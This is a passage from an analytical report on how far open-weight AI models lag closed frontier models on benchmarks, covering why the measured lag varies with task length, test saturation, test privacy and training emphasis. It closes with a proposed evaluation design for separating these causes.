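DeepSeek V4 Pro's results also look more even across questions and agent tasks when compared with those of a weaker closed model. In CAISI's April evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF Archive Diamond, about the same as V4 Pro, and was a few points behind it on most of the question benchmarks. Poor results on hard agent tasks therefore occur in closed models below the frontier as well as in open-weight models.

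A large gap in points on agent tasks can also reflect a short lag, because closed models had just improved quickly on them. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 46% on CTF Archive Diamond, and GPT-5.5 scored 71% eleven weeks later. The same two models differ by about five points on GPQA Diamond. In cybersecurity, where the gap in points looks large, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older. This lag is shorter than the 6.1 months for GLM-5.2's overall score.

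PortBench gives better evidence of a longer lag. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on it, far above GLM-5.2's 42%, so GLM-5.2 was more than 4.3 months behind on that benchmark. On the science questions, GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.6 or better. CAISI's tables include too few older models to calculate exactly how many months longer the lag is on PortBench than on the science questions.

### Two numbers for Kimi K3.1 Pro

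Raschka's estimate of the lag is the most recent one based on a combined score, and one of the shortest. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions, so its scores are harder to compare over time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on September 1, 2026. Counting from that date, Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days on December 3. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

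The 64-day release lag measures how quickly Moonshot followed Anthropic. The 93-day figure measures how old the best downloadable level of ability was on December 3, which is more useful to someone choosing a model that day. Epoch's May 2026 average of four months uses daily readings of this second kind, so the 64-day figure is not directly comparable with it. Measured daily, Kimi's lag averaged about 79 days, or 2.6 months, from November 4 to December 3.

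Even that comparison mixes two indexes, and the choice of index can matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1's lag was 130 days (4.3 months) at release on Raschka's measure, but 1.5 months on the ECI and 3.0 months on time horizons. DeepSeek-V3's lag was 3.5 months on both the ECI and time horizons, but 9.8 months on the version of the Intelligence Index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* That version relies on hard, recent benchmarks and, according to the page, ranks older, low-scoring models unreliably.

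Kimi's lag also describes only the best open-weight model. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. An organization that could not use a Chinese model would therefore have been almost six months behind the closed frontier, about twice as far as one that could.

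## Why the two kinds of lag differ

Time horizons put the two Qwen models much further behind the closed frontier than question-answering benchmarks did. But they gave the four DeepSeek models the same average lag as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so any explanation has to allow for cases where the difference disappears. The four main possible explanations are errors that add up over a long task, tests that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, test material that developers have already seen, and differences in what developers train their models to do. Unless credited to a source, the success rates, odds and lags below are calculations from published figures.

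### Errors that compound

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If r is the failure rate and t is the human time, then:

**success probability = exp(−r t)**

**50% time horizon = ln 2 / r**

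Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 12.5% for a three-hour task.

The same arithmetic applies to steps. An agent that fails 2% of steps and never recovers from a failure has an even chance of completing about 34 steps in a row. If it fails 1% of steps, it has the same chance of completing about 69. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the agent's horizon, but raises its score on a test of single steps by one point, from 98% to 99%.

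The table shows what Ord's model predicts for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o3, given their horizons of 31.2 and 92.2 minutes.

| Human time for the task | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 26% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 7% | 41% |
| 8 hours | Under 0.1% | 3% |

The two models look almost equal on one-minute tasks and very different on one-hour tasks. In Ord's model, though, the lag in months is the same at both lengths, because a single number, the failure rate, determines an agent's success at every length. An older closed model with R1-0528's failure rate would have matched it on one-minute and eight-hour tasks alike, since its failures would have compounded in the same way. Counting back to that model therefore gives the same lag for short and long tasks.

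Compounding makes short tests less precise. On 200 one-minute questions, R1-0528 would get about four wrong and o3 one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rule that treats two models as equal unless the difference is statistically significant would then underestimate the lag.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured compounding directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to add up the numbers for a long series of those words. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, only many correct lookups and additions. They found the longest series each model could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 just over 100.

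If each model failed at a constant rate, GPT-5 would fail about 0.01% of steps and R1 about 0.2%, so both would score almost 100% on a test of single steps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also closed, managed only 120 steps, so the gap is more between GPT-5 and all the other models than between closed and open-weight models.

The lag in months would depend on task length only if open-weight and closed models differed in something besides their failure rate. They may differ in how they respond to their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without a reasoning stage made more errors when their context contained their earlier errors. This happened even with very large open-weight models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. A developer that adopted reasoning late could therefore be further behind on long tasks than on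 short ones. However, this doesn't explain Qwen2-72B's long lag, because GPT-4, the closed model it was matched with, had no reasoning stage either.

Another possibility is that the failure rate changes during a task. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 10 minutes for R1-0528, but METR measured less than four. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve whose second parameter lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption that the rate is constant. He noted that the second parameter was usually around 0.6 and had changed little as models improved. If open-weight and closed models have the same value for this parameter, they still rank in the same order at every task length, and the lag still doesn't depend on length.

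The failure rate may not actually fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. This is possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for both R1-0528 and o3.

Zhao also found that a step can become harder when it is part of a longer task. He gave the open-weight Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

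A score on short tasks can therefore overstate how well a model will do the same work as part of a long task. This would add to the open-weight lag only if the effect were smaller for closed models. Zhao tested two small open-weight models and no closed ones, so this is still unknown.

### Ceilings and floors

On a nearly saturated test, models of quite different ability get nearly the same score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests was only about eight questions. If several closed models released over a year all score between 94% and 96%, a couple of lucky answers can change which of them an open-weight model matches, and so change its release lag by many months. If the open-weight model gets the highest score, no closed model has matched it and its release lag is undefined.

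When a benchmark is saturated, the time a question takes people also stops predicting how hard it is for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Weaker models did worse on questions that took people longer, but the best models did about equally well on all of them, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably. METR also found that horizons for science questions and contest mathematics were between 50 and 200 minutes, similar to those for software tasks. Some questions therefore take people a long time to answer, even though a model needs few actions to answer them.

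Comparing odds instead of percentages partly corrects for a ceiling. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly has odds of nine to one, and one that answers 95% correctly has odds of 19 to one. The second model's odds are about twice as high, although the scores differ by only five points. The table applies this comparison to CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds relative to GLM-5.2's |
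|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 times |
| FrontierScience (science questions) | 74.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software agent tasks) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 times |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cyber agent tasks) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 times |
| PortBench (software agent tasks) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 times |

The ceiling on GPQA Diamond hides some of the gap, but it can't fully explain why GLM-5.2 looks close to the frontier on questions, because FrontierScience has no such ceiling and its gap is the smallest in the table.

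A ceiling can also make a gap appear to widen when a test gets harder. *NIBench* (2026) gave 19 models 56 brain-imaging tasks in the same agent framework, once with a protocol to follow and once without. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best closed and best open-weight scores was 0.149 with the protocol and 0.291 without it. Open-weight models may be worse at planning their own work, but a ceiling could also have contributed to the difference.

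But the best closed score with the protocol was 0.994, which left almost no room for a larger gap. Without the protocol, the best closed model's shortfall from a perfect score grew more than eightfold, from 0.006 to 0.051, while the best open-weight model's roughly doubled, from 0.155 to 0.342. Which side lost more therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a multiple of the original shortfall. The comparison also doesn't show how the strongest open-weight models would do, because it used only ones that could run locally. The largest of the top scorers had 122 billion parameters.

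Long tasks have the opposite problem when they are too hard. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and the closed Grok 4.20 both solved none of the 46 tasks, while Grok 4.5 solved 13. This tie doesn't show that Kimi had caught up with Grok 4.20. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that the small open-weight Gemma 4 26B was close to GPT-5 on shorter tool-use tasks and worse on the longest ones. But GPT-5 passed only 10% of the longest tasks, and an even smaller open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, passed 16%. With so few successes on either side, these results are weak evidence of the lag on long tasks.

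### Public and private tests

Benchmark questions posted online can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also adjust a model repeatedly until it does well on a public test. Either would raise the model's score without an equal gain in ability on new problems. If this happened more with open-weight models than with closed ones, public tests would understate how far open-weight models lag.

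The analysis that used thresholds to measure catch-up times on 17 benchmarks found that, in 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The gap had grown on both sets since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The analysts suspect that open-weight developers are failing to filter test questions out of their training data, training towards the tests, or both.

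The longer private lag may have other causes. Testers use outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and some of these hosts may run open-weight models slightly badly. Some of the private tests are also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' systems during testing. If this exposure helped closed models, it made the private lag look longer than it is.

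The private tests also differ from the public ones in other ways, which is a bigger problem. Seven of the nine public benchmarks are ordinary question sets, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The private ones include METR's time horizons, two sets of FrontierMath problems, two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, and WeirdML, where models write and improve machine learning programs. The analysts had the same problem when they compared subjects, because reasoning tests showed the largest gap but all three were private.

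METR's tasks are mostly private. According to METR, both the problem and the solution are public for only 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1. METR's longer tasks are therefore harder to train on in advance than GPQA Diamond, as well as being longer. If an open-weight model has a longer lag on METR's tasks, either difference could be the reason.

Removing METR's public tasks would not settle the matter. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) tried repeating the original study with only fully private tasks. Thomas Kwa replied that only 32 HCAST tasks were fully private. Another 22 had public problems, and 35 had both public problems and public solutions. Kwa wrote that with only the 32 private tasks, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were more difficult at all among those under an hour. The suite therefore can't separate the effect of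 task length from the effect of privacy.

CAISI's two software benchmarks are a closer comparison because both consist of agent tasks. GPT-5.5's advantage in odds was much larger on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, which is consistent with public tests overstating the ability of open-weight models. But rewriting a whole program for PortBench probably also takes longer than a typical SWE-Bench repair.

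DeepSeek's average lag is the same on METR's tasks as on Epoch's combined index, which is the best evidence against a large effect from keeping tests private. Epoch's index includes many public benchmarks, so if public tests generally made open-weight models look better than they are, the lag should have been longer on METR's tasks. Training on public tests may be common among some developers and rare among others, or it may have become more common since mid-2025.

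### What developers train for

Open-weight developers may have put more effort into some skills than others. METR points out that reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on tasks that take few resources to run and score. Science and mathematics questions fit this description. A long agent task takes more computing power to run and may yield only a single pass or fail after hours of work, so a developer with less computing power has a reason to start with science and mathematics questions.

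WeirdML provides some evidence for this. A model writes a program for an unusual machine learning problem, sees the program's output and score, and can revise it, with five attempts in all. In 2025 the benchmark's creator compared open-weight and closed models on 19 such problems. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, they still hadn't matched the advance that began with it, despite new DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models.

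On METR's tasks, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. Privacy is unlikely to explain the difference, since WeirdML is private and METR's tasks mostly are too. Task length might explain it, since *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives o1-preview a horizon of 6.2 hours on WeirdML's problems, against 22 minutes on METR's. But language models guessed the human times behind the 6.2 hours, and the creator's own guesses for three of the problems were three to eight times shorter. The kind of programming involved is at least as plausible an explanation as length.

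Training for long tasks can also change the ranking of open-weight models. *KLong* (2026) describes a model with 106 billion parameters trained specifically for very long tasks. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published AI research, it beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking by 11.28%. Developers may therefore be able to fix a weakness on long tasks without building a larger model, though a gain on one benchmark might not carry over to others.

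AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects from Artificial Analysis, provides the clearest evidence against a fixed weakness on agent work. Agents search through hundreds of emails, messages and data files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and reports. All 91 scored tasks are private. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the open-weight Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816.

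On AA-Briefcase, a private test of agent work, Fable 5 was the only closed model above K3. It had been out for about 48 days when Moonshot published K3's weights, so K3's release lag on this test was about 48 days. K3 therefore looked closer to the frontier than on Raschka's combined measure, where its lag was 95 days.

The next Kimi model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lagged closed models by about the same amount on both measures. It was rated 1672 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* in December 2026. The first closed models with higher ratings came out in September, so it lagged by between one and just over two months when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. On the combined measure, it lagged by 64 days.

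An open-weight model can be ahead of a closed model on one private agent test and far behind it on another. GLM-5.2 ranked third when Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June, one place above GPT-5.5 (*Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026), but GPT-5.5 was far ahead on PortBench. Preparing business documents and rewriting software are different skills, and the two developers may have trained for them to different degrees. Neither privacy nor a general weakness in using tools can explain the reversal.

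*UniACE* (2026) found similar reversals on other agent benchmarks when it ran four models in the same scaffold. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 85% on a simulated telephone-support test, compared with 35% for the closed Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 mini, also closed, did best on a test of retail customer service.

Unlike a time horizon, AA-Briefcase gives partial credit and compares the quality of finished documents, so a model can rate highly without completing a task correctly. In June, Fable 5 led the ranking but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. An agent that completes most of a METR task usually still fails it. K3's result shows that an open-weight model can do long agent work nearly as well as the best closed models, but not that it can finish long tasks without an error as often.

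Artificial Analysis also found that performance fell more for weaker models than for stronger ones when a requirement depended on information from more files. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, which applies to weak closed models as well as weak open-weight ones.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

An evaluator could distinguish between most of these explanations by testing the same models on four sets of tasks: short public, short private, long public, and long private. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of lags.

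| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Compounding errors alone | Similar lags on all four sets, with larger gaps in scores on long tasks |
| Ceilings | Short or undefined lags only where scores are close to 100% |
| Exposure to public tests | Longer lags on private tasks, whether short or long |
| A particular weakness on long tasks | Longer lags on long tasks, whether public or private |
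| Training emphasis | Lags that vary by subject within each set |

The sets would need to cover the same subjects, or a difference between software and science could look like an effect of length. An evaluator could use Zhao's design to control for this, making a short task the first part of a long one and checking the agent's work at the same point in both. If open-weight models fell further behind on that shared part when the task was longer, the longer task would have to be the cause, since the work would be identical.

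To isolate the effect of keeping tasks private, the evaluator could write new tasks and publish a random half of them with solutions. Later models could then train on only the published half. If open-weight models gained more on that half than closed models did, public exposure would be the cause of the difference. But the test would take at least one generation of models, probably several months.

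Every model should have the same token budget, large enough that models rarely fail by running out. The evaluator should run the open-weight models on its own machines, to rule out faults at a hosting provider. Scaffolds are harder to equalize. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that it is still an open problem to measure how much of the ability to do such tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. Running each model in both a shared scaffold and its developer's own would at least show whether the choice of scaffold changes the lag.

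The comparison also needs closed models from at least the previous 18 months. Without them, an open-weight model that is a year behind would have no closed model to match. The evaluator would have to test each closed model before its developer withdrew it.

Timing people on the tasks would cost less than it did in METR's studies. Kwa put that cost at more than $150,000 for the original tasks. A release lag depends only on the order of the models' scores, so rough human times would be enough, as long as they reliably separated the short tasks from the long ones.

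Some of the data already exists, since the 17 benchmarks include SimpleBench, a private set of short questions, and Terminal-Bench, a public set of agent tasks. Open-weight models should be further behind on SimpleBench if privacy matters more than the kind of task, and further behind on Terminal-Bench if agent work is the main difficulty. This comparison would be only a rough first test, because many Terminal-Bench scores come from outside submitters who used different scaffolds.
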